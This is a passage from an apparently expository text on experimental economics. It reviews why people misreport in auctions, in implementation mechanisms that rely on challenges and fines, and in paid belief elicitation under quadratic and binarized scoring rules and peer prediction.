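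Far more bids were truthful in an ascending version, where the screen showed each win as soon as a bidder had secured an item, than in the sealed-bid version. When the experimenters hid the wins until the clock reached its highest price, truthful bids were much less common at first, even though the price rose in the same way.

Kagel and Levin also ran an ascending auction for a single item that ended when only one bidder was left, but bidders couldn't see when the others quit. The 13 subjects often overbid at first, but had almost stopped overbidding by the last 15 auctions. As in other clock auctions, every winning overbid lost money. This probably helped subjects learn not to overbid, though they may not have learned that truthful bidding is best.

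In Harstad's *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (2001), subjects who had bid in an ascending auction later bid closer to their values in sealed second-price auctions. Harstad concluded that they had partly learned to consider prices one by one, but had mostly learned that overbidding loses money. That lesson might make them bid too little in a third-price auction, where bidding above one's value can be profitable.

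Harstad also had people go through a list of prices and mark each one they would accept. Each person's highest accepted price was their bid, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. On average people now bid too little, and their bids varied widely. Considering prices one by one is therefore not enough to make people bid truthfully.

Experience outside the laboratory may help even less. The eBay traders described earlier bid for a token whose value was in the range of the silver dollars they usually traded. Some economists cited the experiment as evidence that experienced bidders don't overbid, but Kagel and Levin point out that 37.5 percent of the traders' bids were above value. They compare the traders with professional wool buyers in an earlier experiment, who earned less than students in a laboratory market because they largely ignored the subtle differences between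 that market and the one they knew.

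## The view that people want something the design left out

A bidder who offers $50 for a $40 token may simply enjoy winning. Some economists think false reports can be sensible choices by people with goals the designer ignored, such as winning for its own sake, avoiding risk or regret, or getting back at somebody.

Nearly any choice is sensible for someone with the right goal, so this explanation needs a check that doesn't rely on the choice itself. If people misreport because of a preference, they should keep doing so after someone explains the rules and incentives properly. If they misreport to beat or hurt a rival, they should stop when the rival is a computer, or when the experimenter offers the same payoffs as a simple choice among lotteries.

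### High bids in first-price auctions

Goals other than average profit have the clearest role in first-price auctions, which have no dominant strategy. Suppose *n* bidders have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each rival bids a fixed fraction of their value. A bid of *b* then beats all *n* − 1 rivals with a probability proportional to *b*ⁿ⁻¹. A bidder with value *v* who cares only about average profit maximizes (*v* − *b*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹ and should bid

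*b* = ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*v*.

This is the equilibrium bid of people who are indifferent to risk. In most experiments, people bid more.

Cox, Smith and Walker, whose dispute with Harrison came up earlier, attributed the high bids to a dislike of risk. A higher bid reduces the profit from winning but makes it less likely that the bidder gets nothing. A common way to model this is to assume that a profit of *x* is worth *x*ʳ to the bidder, where *r* is less than 1. The best bid becomes (*n* − 1)*v*/(*n* − 1 + *r*). For a value of $60, the two kinds of bidder would bid:

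| Bidders | Indifferent to risk (*r* = 1) | Dislikes risk (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30.00 | $40.00 |
| 4 | $45.00 | $51.43 |
| 6 | $50.00 | $54.55 |

A person with *r* = 0.5 would accept $5 for certain instead of an even chance of $20 or nothing. Multiplying every profit by the same number doesn't change this person's best bid, which fits the earlier results with higher stakes.

The survey by Kagel and Levin describes evidence for and against this account. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey estimated an *r* of about 0.5 in two-bidder auctions. They also found that pleasure in winning explained the bids quite well on its own, but did not improve the fit once the model included risk aversion. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu compared four models on auctions with three and six bidders, and equilibrium bidding by people who dislike risk fitted best overall. But a model can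 fit well because its one free parameter picks up the effects of other causes. The people who seemed most afraid of risk in first-price auctions seemed most fond of it in BDM. In another experiment, Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Elena Katok told bidders only their total earnings over ten auctions. This should make a single loss matter less to someone who dislikes risk, so the model predicts lower bids, but bids did not fall.

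The evidence that people overbid to avoid regret is no stronger. Bidders may regret bidding too little if they lose and learn that a slightly higher bid would have won, or bidding too much if they win and learn the second-highest bid. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay tested this in auctions with four bidders, where the equilibrium bid is 75 percent of value. Subjects bid about 87 percent when they knew that losers would learn the winning bid, compared with 79 percent when they knew that nobody would learn the others' bids. But when Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok ran a similar experiment with two computer rivals, the prospect of learning the winning bid made almost no difference (76.0 percent versus 76.4). Kagel and Levin also doubt that Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay's result is statistically significant, because the test used bids averaged across subjects.

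In the most informative check, Robert Dorsey and Laura Razzolini had each subject bid against three computers programmed to make the equilibrium bid. The subjects also made equivalent choices among lotteries that showed each option's chance of winning and profit. For the lower three-quarters of values, average choices were essentially the same in both tasks, including in the middle of the range, where people bid above the equilibrium. They were evidently willing to give up some profit for a better chance of winning even without an auction or a rival. At the highest values, people bid more in the auction than in the lottery task. That gap disappeared when the experimenters told bidders their chance of winning, so it was probably due to miscalculation. The same subjects therefore seem to have bid high partly from preference and partly by mistake.

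### Spite and the pleasure of winning

Risk aversion can't explain why people overbid in a second-price auction, because bidding one's true value does at least as well as any other bid, whatever rivals bid. Spite could explain it, and so could pleasure in winning, but the two motives lead to different patterns of bids.

Suppose a spiteful bidder would pay α dollars to reduce the winner's profit by $1. This bidder has a reason to bid above their own value, because a losing bid may set the price the winner pays. If the rivals bid truthfully and their values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the bidder should add α(100 − *v*)/(1 + α) to their own value, *v*. With α = 0.1, a bidder with a value of $40 should add $5.45, but one with a value of $90 should add only 91 cents, because few rivals are likely to have higher values. A bidder who gets $5 worth of pleasure from winning should add $5 whatever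 their value. The students in the sealed-bid auctions described earlier added a roughly constant amount, which looks more like pleasure in winning than spite.

Enjoyment of winning explains overbidding less well when the size of losses changes. If losses are multiplied by some number, a bidder who enjoys winning should divide their overbid by the same number. In the first series of auctions run by Georganas and colleagues, students overbid by 2.79 on average. This overbid should have grown to about 28 when losses were a tenth as large and shrunk to 0.14 when they were 20 times as large. It moved in those directions but by far less, to 7.46 and 1.07.

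Kagel and Levin argue that spite, like pleasure in winning, should cause just as much overbidding in ascending clock auctions, where people hardly overbid. A spiteful bidder in a clock auction can raise a rival's price by staying in too long.

James Andreoni, Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim found better evidence of spite by varying what bidders knew. Subjects bid in three markets at once, with the same value in each. They knew no rival's value in one market, one rival's value in another and every rival's value in the third. They overbid much more often when they knew their rivals' values. A bidder with a value of 40 who knows that a rival's value is 80 can bid 79 and nearly eliminate the rival's profit, without losing money if the rival bids truthfully. A bidder without that information risks winning and paying more than 40. In the market where subjects knew no rival's value, 85.5 percent of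 bids were truthful in the last ten periods. So people may be spiteful when they risk little by it, but this doesn't explain why they overbid when they know nothing about their rivals.

David Cooper and Hanming Fang obtained the opposite result in two-bidder auctions. Giving subjects a noisy signal of the rival's value increased truthful bidding, especially when the signal was more accurate. They also let some subjects buy such signals, and the people who overbid most bought them most often. Kagel and Levin take this as a sign that less rational people make both mistakes, overbidding and buying signals. But a spiteful bidder would have a good use for the information, so the purchases alone don't show whether these bidders were irrational or spiteful. The increase in truthful bidding is harder to reconcile with spite.

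Jason Shogren, Gregory Parkhurst and Chris McIntosh gave bidders a financial reason to hurt their rivals by running 20 second-price auctions as a tournament. The bidder with the most points at the end received $120, the runner-up $80 and each of the bottom three only $5, so reducing a winner's profit could improve a bidder's own rank. But bids averaged only 0.96 above value, compared with 6.28 in ordinary auctions. Some extremely high bids probably inflated the second figure, since values went up to only 20 and those bids varied enormously. Even so, if spite were the main cause of overbidding, the tournament should have increased it.

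People misreport in BDM even though they have no rival. Sellers of the $2 card couldn't beat or punish anyone, and a seller who enjoyed making a sale would have asked for too little, whereas most errors were asking for too much. Comparing BDM with a second-price auction doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because errors also cost different amounts in the two. Georganas and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison by Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux, who found that overbidding costs more in the auction than in BDM when there are three or more bidders. People might therefore report differently in the two even if they had no feelings about their rivals.

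### A procedure for punishing false claims

Goals that the design left out have done more damage in mechanisms that rely on one participant to punish another. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know what a good is worth, but a court can't verify it. They want the price to depend on the value, so the buyer has to state it, but would pay less by understating it. In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a solution called subgame-perfect implementation, a sequence of moves in which a false claim is unprofitable as long as everyone makes their best choice at each later stage.

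Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, used a simple version in which the good is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer:

1. The buyer claims that the good is worth 70 or 20. If the seller accepts the claim, they trade at half that amount.
2. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives an offer to buy the good for 5 more than the claimed value.
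3. If the buyer takes the offer, the seller receives the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller pays a fine of 25 too.

When the good is worth 70, the main possibilities are:

| Buyer's claim | What happens next | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No challenge | 35 | 35 |
| 70 | Challenge, buyer refuses offer | −25 | −25 |
| 20 | No challenge | 60 | 10 |
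| 20 | Challenge, buyer takes offer | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | Challenge, buyer refuses offer | −25 | −25 |

A buyer who has falsely claimed a value of 20 and is challenged can still buy the good for 25, and gains by doing so. A seller who expects this will challenge the lie and earn 50 instead of 10. A buyer who expects the challenge does better by telling the truth, which earns 35 instead of 20. An honest buyer would refuse to pay 75 for a good worth 70, so the seller has no reason to challenge an honest claim.

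### Retaliation against justified challenges

The argument fails if a buyer who has lied would rather punish the seller than take the offer. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that many would. In the paper's version, the seller could make a costly effort to raise the good's value from 120 to 260, and the fines were 250. A buyer who claimed 240 instead of 260 paid 175 instead of 190 if the seller did not challenge. If the seller challenged, the buyer could still buy the good for 245. Refusing that offer cost the buyer 15 and the seller 745, or about 2 cents for each dollar the seller lost.

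Fehr and colleagues report in their online appendix that when sellers had made a high effort and justifiably challenged such small lies, buyers refused the offer 94 percent of the time. Of the sellers who had made a high effort and then faced a small lie, 72 percent thought the buyer was unlikely to accept or never would. Sellers challenged only 26 percent of these lies, and buyers told small lies 54 percent of the time. When the experimenters later allowed people to opt out of the mechanism, buyers did so 58 percent of the time.

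Carelessness doesn't explain these refusals, because someone choosing at random would refuse half the time, and someone who makes errors but tends to choose what pays better would refuse less often. Two weeks before the game, subjects filled in a questionnaire about how readily they return bad treatment. After high effort, buyers who scored above the median were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie than those who scored below it, even after the researchers accounted for what each buyer expected the seller to do.

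To see how much of this behaviour came from misunderstanding, Fehr and colleagues trained a new set of subjects. They told them what was in the other side's financial interest at each stage, and had them play six rounds against a computer that always acted on its own financial interest. Small lies after high effort fell to 19 percent, and sellers challenged 72 percent of them. Training also appears to have reduced retaliation, although the researchers conclude that it did not. After high effort, trained buyers refused 23 of the 42 offers that followed challenges to small lies, or 55 percent, compared with 94 percent earlier. Some of the original refusals may therefore have come from misunderstanding, but even trained buyers gave up money to punish the seller in more than half of these cases.

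Reducing the fines to 80, with slightly lower prices, caused a different problem. An honest buyer earned 90 if the seller accepted the claim but lost 80 after an unjustified challenge. A buyer who claimed the lowest possible value, 100, was sure to earn at least 75. After high effort, 41 percent of claims were 100, and nearly all of these came from people who had turned down an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. For someone who dislikes risk and fears an unjustified challenge, this lie is reasonable insurance.

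In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the work, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening saw little hope for such mechanisms unless designers made them proof against retaliation. By 2021 they had a redesign that also uses the seller's anger. Both sides state the value at the same time, and if their statements differ, the seller pays a fine before deciding whether to challenge. An honest seller who has just been fined because the buyer lied has reason to be angry. The seller also has less to lose by challenging, because with the earlier prices and fines, a seller whose challenge fails gives up 175 instead of 425. In the first ten rounds, about three-quarters of buyers told the truth after high effort, compared with fewer than half under the original rules.

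### Lies that remain when retaliation is expensive

Aghion and colleagues chose their numbers to make retaliation unattractive. In the example above, a buyer who refuses a justified offer gives up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents per dollar of damage. Retaliation mostly disappeared. Sellers challenged 93 percent of lies, and buyers then took the offer more than 90 percent of the time. But when the good was worth 70, buyers still claimed it was worth 20 in 31 percent of cases, and the rate of these lies settled at about a quarter.

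These buyers seem to have misjudged the sellers. In a follow-up with 45 buyers, the researchers paid for accurate predictions:

| | Buyers' average prediction | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seller challenges an honest claim of 70 | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Seller challenges a false claim of 20 | 58.7% | 85.0% |

At the actual rates, honesty earned about 30 on average and lying about 26. At the predicted rates, honesty would have earned about 17 and lying about 37. Subjects who always lied never found out what would happen after an honest claim, so experience didn't correct their beliefs. When Aghion and colleagues prohibited challenges to claims of 70, lies fell to 7 percent in the sessions where subjects had already played ten rounds. This is good evidence that fear of an unjustified challenge had caused most of the lies.

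The predictions also suggest that some buyers wanted to be honest, which helped the designer. In 73 percent of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that lying would pay better. The true share may be smaller, because the correct predictions were close to 0 and 100 percent, where random errors in people's answers go mostly in one direction.

The mechanism is also fragile when the buyer and seller are slightly unsure of the good's value. Suppose each privately sees a signal that is right 95 percent of the time. A buyer with a low signal honestly claims a value of 20, and the seller challenges. If the buyer thinks the seller would challenge only after a high signal, the two signals conflict and the good is worth 45 on average, so the buyer should accept the offer at 25. But then a seller with a low signal can also profit by challenging. In the experiment, such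 false challenges rose from 5 to 21 percent, and the share of buyers who lied after a high signal rose from 31 to 46 percent. Buyers lied about as often when the signals were right 99 percent of the time.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, designed a two-stage mechanism to deal with this fragility. Its main feature is simultaneous reporting, and in theory it still works with slight uncertainty about the value and under many assumptions about how people reason. In their experiments it worked well at getting people to tell the truth, with and without that uncertainty, and it produced more truthful reports and more efficient outcomes than several mechanisms others had proposed. Since the design changes several features at once, its success doesn't show whether retaliation, mistaken beliefs or uncertainty had done the most harm. But Chen and colleagues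 also found that people were willing to use it when they had the choice, whereas most buyers had opted out of the version with large fines.

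## Does explaining the payments make people report beliefs more truthfully?

Economists often pay people for forecasts, as Aghion and colleagues did when they asked buyers to predict how sellers would respond to a lie. Forecasts also make a simple test of honesty, because an experimenter can supply the true odds and vary how much people know about the payments. If people misreport because the payments confuse them, a clearer explanation should help. If they dislike risk, a payment rule under which attitudes to risk don't matter should help instead. And if a false report barely lowers their pay, telling them so could make them less careful.

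### Why squared errors reward the truth

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *q* for an event and is paid $8 times *q* if it happens and $8 times (1 − *q*) if it doesn't. This rule rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 80 percent would earn $5.44 on average by reporting 80 percent and $6.40 by reporting 100 percent.

The quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes the square of the error instead. It pays *a* − *b*(1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *a* − *bq*² if it doesn't, where *a* and *b* are fixed amounts of money. The average payment is

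*a* − *b*[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *a* − *bp*(1 − *p*) − *b*(*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and reduces the payment otherwise. Reporting truthfully therefore pays the most on average, but small errors cost little, as in a second-price auction.

A forecaster who dislikes risk has a reason to shade the report. If *a* and *b* are both $8, an honest report of 80 percent pays $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't, or $6.72 on average. A report of 50 percent pays $6 for certain. Let *u*′ be the value to the forecaster of one more dollar on top of a given payment. The best report then satisfies

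*q*/(1 − *q*) = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*u*′(payment if it happens)/*u*′(payment if it doesn't)].

For any report above 50 percent, the payment is larger if the event happens. A risk-averse person therefore values another dollar less if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the last ratio is below 1 and the reported odds are lower than the true odds. The bidder with *r* = 0.5 in the previous section would report about 74 percent instead of 80.

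Dislike of risk alone does not explain why many people with moderate beliefs report exactly 50 percent. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, showed that loss aversion could explain it.

### Paying in chances of winning

The binarized scoring rule keeps the squared error but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, gave it its name. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if the squared error is smaller. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't. Overall, it is

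1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²,

which is again highest when *q* equals *p*. There are only two possible results, the prize or no prize, so there is no safe middle payment for a cautious person to aim at. Anyone who wants the prize should maximize the chance of getting it. The rule even works for many people who distort probabilities, as long as a higher chance of winning still looks better to them. It fails if the forecaster has something else at stake in the event.

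Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink had already given a reason to doubt this solution in 1999, when they found that people paid in lottery chances were less risk-neutral than people paid in money.

Hossain and Okui's own experiment, reported in their working paper *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), was more encouraging. 153 students in Japan forecast the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they knew. Each student made one paid forecast under each rule, after ten practice rounds with both. Reports were closer to the true odds under the binarized rule.

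Seeing both rules may have made the purpose of the experiment obvious, and Hossain and Okui had dropped some of the largest errors from their analysis. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, avoided both problems by comparing 60 students in Melbourne who started with the quadratic rule to 60 who started with the binarized rule, and by keeping every answer. When the odds were not 50-50, the answers of students who disliked risk were off by an average of 15 percentage points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized rule. For the other students, the two rules gave similar results.

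This supports the theory about risk, but students' reports were still too close to 50 percent under the binarized rule. In the four urns with uneven odds, the true probabilities were on average 32.5 points away from 50 percent, while students' reports were only 24 points away under the binarized rule and 22 under the quadratic rule. Doing better than a rule with a known flaw doesn't show that the binarized rule's incentives make people honest.

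### Urns with known odds

Danz and colleagues tested the incentives themselves. Their main experiment had about 60 Pittsburgh undergraduates in each group. In each of ten rounds, a random draw selected a red urn or a blue one. Students knew the chance of red, such as 3 in 10, and had to report how likely the urn was to be red. To answer honestly, they only had to repeat that number.

The prize was $8, and everyone learned that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it. One group also received a description of the binarized rule, saw the exact chances of winning as they moved a slider, and saw after each round what chance their report had earned. Suppose the chance of red is 80 percent. The slider would then offer these choices, among others, though students did not see the last column:

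| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if urn is red | Chance of winning if urn is blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (truthful) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A student who reports 70 percent loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely, this lowers the student's chance of winning, but only by one percentage point, or 8 cents on average. The experimenters paid for two of each student's 30 guesses, which reduced the average cost of a misstatement to about half a cent.

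The other groups faced the same payments but knew different things about them. One had full details and a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. Another had no numbers at all. A third started without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. The last two columns cover only the rounds in which the odds were not 50-50, and give false reports as a share of all reports in those rounds:

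| What students knew about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False, towards 50% | False, towards nearest extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No details | 21.7% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback only, first two rounds | 21.7% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback only, last two rounds | 34.2% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

Students given full details of the payments misreported almost twice as often as those given none. Their errors were large, averaging about 17 percentage points, and did not become less frequent over the ten rounds. Only 15 percent of them told the truth every time, compared with half of the students given no details.

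### What went wrong

About a fifth of the reports were false in the group that wasn't given details about the payments, even though the answer was on the screen. This shows how much confusion there was about the question itself. When the odds were uneven, 20.3 percent of that group's reports were false, compared with 52.8 percent in the group given full details, so most of the errors in the group with full details came from something about the payments.

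Some students may have misreported because they wanted similar chances of winning whichever urn came up, even if that lowered their overall chance. Others seem to have miscalculated. One wrote afterwards that a constant 75 percent chance of winning was the best available, although an honest report would have given an overall chance of 84 percent whenever the odds were 80-20. Ordinary risk aversion probably wasn't the cause, because the binarized rule should make it irrelevant and students' choices in separate gambles did not predict who would misreport.

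The calculator helps to separate these possibilities. It reduced false reports at uneven odds from 52.8 to 39.8 percent, and the remaining false reports no longer leaned towards the centre. Danz and colleagues estimate that students' failure to combine the two chances of winning caused about a quarter of the false reports in the group with full details. They attribute another 37 percent to other features of the incentives, and the rest to the task. The first figure may be too low, because the calculator mainly helped students who did well on a test of careful thinking, and the others may still have had trouble combining the chances.

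Every group faced the same payments, so the low cost of a false report can't by itself explain the difference between groups. But the students who weren't given the details couldn't see how low that cost was. Those who saw the numbers may have learned from them both a reason to move their reports towards the centre and how little money they would lose by doing so.

False reports became more common in the group that received only feedback, which is evidence against the idea that experience teaches people to report truthfully. Most of the increase was towards the nearest extreme, although Danz and colleagues describe it as the same bias towards the centre. Learning from results may explain this shift. A student who honestly reports a 20 percent chance of red will usually see a blue urn and learn that the report gave them a 96 percent chance of winning. A report of 10 percent would have given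 them 99 percent. The lower report does worse when the urn is red, but that happens less often and is easy to forget.

Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives alone on 162 people, who made no forecasts. Each person chose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, which had the same chances of winning as reports of 0, 10, 20 percent and so on up to 100. They knew the chance that the red ticket in their pair would count. When that chance was 20 percent, about half chose a pair closer to the middle of the range than the best pair, and at most 30 percent chose the best pair. When it was 30 percent, at most 43 percent chose the best pair. These people may have done worse than the students with full details because nobody had told them which choice was best.

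The quadratic rule has the same problem as the binarized rule. In a similar comparison by Danz and colleagues, giving people details of the payments raised false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent.

### A different conclusion about gender and confidence

A bias towards the centre can change what researchers conclude. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men chose to compete more often than equally able women, partly because men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online with California students. The students added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer. They then chose one of the two schemes for another round, and later reported how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth in the tournament.

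All students earned chances of a prize for accurate reports, but only some saw the details. The table compares women with men who had performed equally well:

| | No payment details | Full payment details |
|---|---|---|
| Women's reported chance of coming first | 15 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Women's likelihood of choosing the tournament | 26 points lower | 36 points lower |
| The same, after accounting for reported confidence | 15 points lower | 38 points lower |

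When participants were not given details of the payments, the experiment reproduced the original result. When they were given the details, a researcher would have found no significant difference in confidence between men and women, and concluded that confidence did not help explain why men competed more often. Men's reports were further than women's from an even split among the four ranks, so a shift towards an even split changed them more.

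The example shows how a biased measure could mislead, but it's weaker evidence that this happened here. The groups had only 74 and 68 students, and the 11-point difference between the two gaps (15 points and 4 points) has a standard error of about 8 points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference that large.

### Later tests

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

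In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) set out to test whether explaining the payments makes people report beliefs more truthfully. The study, in October 2025, used forecasts about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate. Lehmann hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but got eight. The registry entry has no results, and eight people would have been too few to settle much.

A larger challenge came from Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, who compared the binarized rule with a version of BDM and with simply asking people, without paying for accuracy. In the usual version of BDM for beliefs, the participant reports a probability *q* and the computer draws a random probability *z*. If *z* is above *q*, the participant wins the prize with probability *z*. Otherwise, they win if the event happens. If all values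 of *z* are equally likely, the chance of winning is

*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2 = (1 + *p*²)/2 − (*q* − *p*)²/2.

Reporting truthfully again gives the best chance of winning the prize, but an error of 10 points lowers that chance by only half a percentage point, half as much as under the binarized rule.

Both methods took participants more time and effort than unpaid questions, and neither produced more accurate reports. The binarized rule produced the largest errors. If people misreported mainly because errors barely reduced their pay, BDM should have produced larger errors than the binarized rule. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized rule. This is surprising if the binarized rule's only problem is that people can't do the arithmetic.

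Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, including *Belief elicitation*, in which Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen compared five paid methods with unpaid questions. An earlier online study, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), found no difference in average accuracy, but people who received a flat fee gave more answers of exactly 50 percent. Payment may be more useful when people have to think hard to form a belief, as in a game against somebody else. When the experimenter has already told them the odds, extra effort can't improve their answers much.

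### When the question itself pulls reports

People may also shift their reports towards the centre for reasons unrelated to payment. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) told participants that honesty was in their interest but gave them no numbers, in line with Danz and colleagues' results. Some participants divided 100 percent between ranking first in a group of four and not ranking first, while others divided it among all four ranks. The average reported chance of ranking first was 38 percent with two options and 22 percent with four, although the payment rule was the same.

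Zihlmann's explanation is that people mix what they believe with an even split among the options. If θ is the belief, *d* the even split and α the weight on it, the report is

(1 − α)θ + α*d*.

The even split, *d*, is 50 percent with two options and 25 percent with four, a difference of 25 points. The average reports differ by 16 points, so α is about 16/25, or 0.64. Removing the even split's influence from either average gives a belief of about 17 percent. One person in four comes first, so people were underconfident on average. A researcher who asked only the two-option question would have called them overconfident.

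The same thing happened, usually to a smaller degree, with urns, sports bets and a German central bank survey of 2,477 people about inflation. Beliefs corrected with Zihlmann's method predicted events and people's behavior better than the original reports did. The correction assumes that people give the even split the same average weight however the question is divided. If people relied on the even split more when given four options than when given a yes-or-no question, the corrected figure would be wrong.

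These results show that hiding the payments has limited benefits. Hiding them removed the pull towards the centre in Danz and colleagues' experiment when people only had to repeat a number, but the wording of the question can still change people's answers when they have to work out their own beliefs.

### Is hiding the payments a remedy?

Danz and colleagues surveyed studies that used the binarized rule and found that about 70 percent gave participants some numbers about the payments. An experimenter who leaves these numbers out will probably get better data. This needn't involve deception, because the experimenter can truthfully say that an honest report maximizes the chance of winning. Few participants seem to mind. Of the 60 students who weren't given the details, only one accepted the offer to see them at the end.

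But it's hard to say the incentives work if people must not see their details. Danz and colleagues call a complete "black box" jarring, since the payments are meant to give people a reason to tell the truth. The students without details may have been honest because they trusted the experimenter's advice, or because repeating a number was the easiest thing to do. If so, a flat fee and a polite request might have worked just as well, and the online comparison suggests this is possible.

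As a compromise, Danz and colleagues also tried describing the rule in words, without listing any chances of winning. The computer draws two random numbers, and a student wins if the urn is red and the report is above the smaller number, or if the urn is blue and the report is below the larger one. The chances are the same as before, and a student who knew enough mathematics could work them out. The rate of false reports was 24.5 percent, close to the rate with no details. However, they doubt that students understood what the description implied, so it may have worked for the same reason as giving no details.

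Hiding the numbers is therefore a reasonable remedy for a short experiment, but needing to hide them means that the payments don't motivate people as the theory assumes. The remedy probably won't keep working where people forecast repeatedly and see what they earn, because the students who received feedback began to misreport more within a few rounds. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise beliefs rather than using more elaborate rules. An experimenter could ask, for example, which result is most likely, and pay only if the answer is right.

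When researchers tell people that honesty pays best, it also has to be true, which is harder to ensure when people forecast the results of their own choices. Suppose a student answers a quiz question and then earns chances of a prize for accurately reporting how likely the answer is to be right. The student could give an answer that is certainly wrong, report a zero percent chance, and be sure to win. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) examines which questions a researcher can pay people to answer without distorting their original choice in this way. For those questions, the researcher can truthfully tell people that they will do best by choosing what they think is best and then reporting what they believe.

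### Paying for agreement when nobody can check the truth

A scoring rule needs a result to compare with the forecast, but there may be none when people report whether a restaurant meal was good. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses other people's reports instead.

Paying people simply for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure that they report truthfully. Suppose a quarter of meals at a restaurant are good. Someone who had a good meal thinks there is a 46 percent chance that another customer did too, and someone who had a bad meal thinks the chance is 18 percent. Even a customer who had a good meal can expect to earn more by saying "bad", because that is more likely to match the other customer's report.

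Peer prediction turns each person's report into a forecast of someone else's report. If Ann says "good", the mechanism forecasts a 46 percent chance that Ben will say "good". If she says "bad", the forecast is 18 percent. The mechanism then pays her for the forecast using a proper scoring rule. If Ben is honest, Ann also does best by being honest, because the mechanism then uses the probability she believes.

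But Ann's best report depends on Ben's. Suppose each customer receives $1 minus the squared error of their forecast. Customers earn 83 cents on average if everyone is honest, but 97 cents if everyone says "bad" regardless of the meal. In that case, nobody can gain by being the only honest one. Everyone saying "good" is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 71 cents. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in such mechanisms.

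Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a repeated game with each other in real time. Players under peer prediction often coordinated on reports that contained no information, while most players without it told the truth consistently. The mechanism therefore gave people a reason to misreport that they hadn't had before.

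The students with the urns lowered their chance of winning when they misreported, but these players chose the report that paid best when they joined others in an uninformative equilibrium. Better explanations won't solve that problem and might help people find the equilibrium sooner. An experimenter also can't honestly promise that the truth always pays best, because which report pays best depends on what the others do.

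Later mechanisms are designed not to reward agreement between uninformative answers. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed having people answer several questions, and rewarding agreement on the same question only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement expected between answers to different questions. If everyone always says "bad", the two rates of agreement are equal and nobody earns anything. But participants have even more to understand. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for situations where nobody can verify the truth, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more honest. Most are so complex that experimenters struggle to explain them to participants, which also makes them hard to test.

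## Do simpler presentation and high stakes make people report truthfully?

A clearer presentation of the same rules should help if people misreport because they misread the rules or can't compare outcomes case by case. If the problem is that mistakes matter too little to them, they should take more care when a career depends on the report. The most precise evidence on presentation comes from auction experiments, and the evidence on high stakes comes from the systems that assign doctors to hospitals and students to universities.

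### Which part of the clock auction helps?

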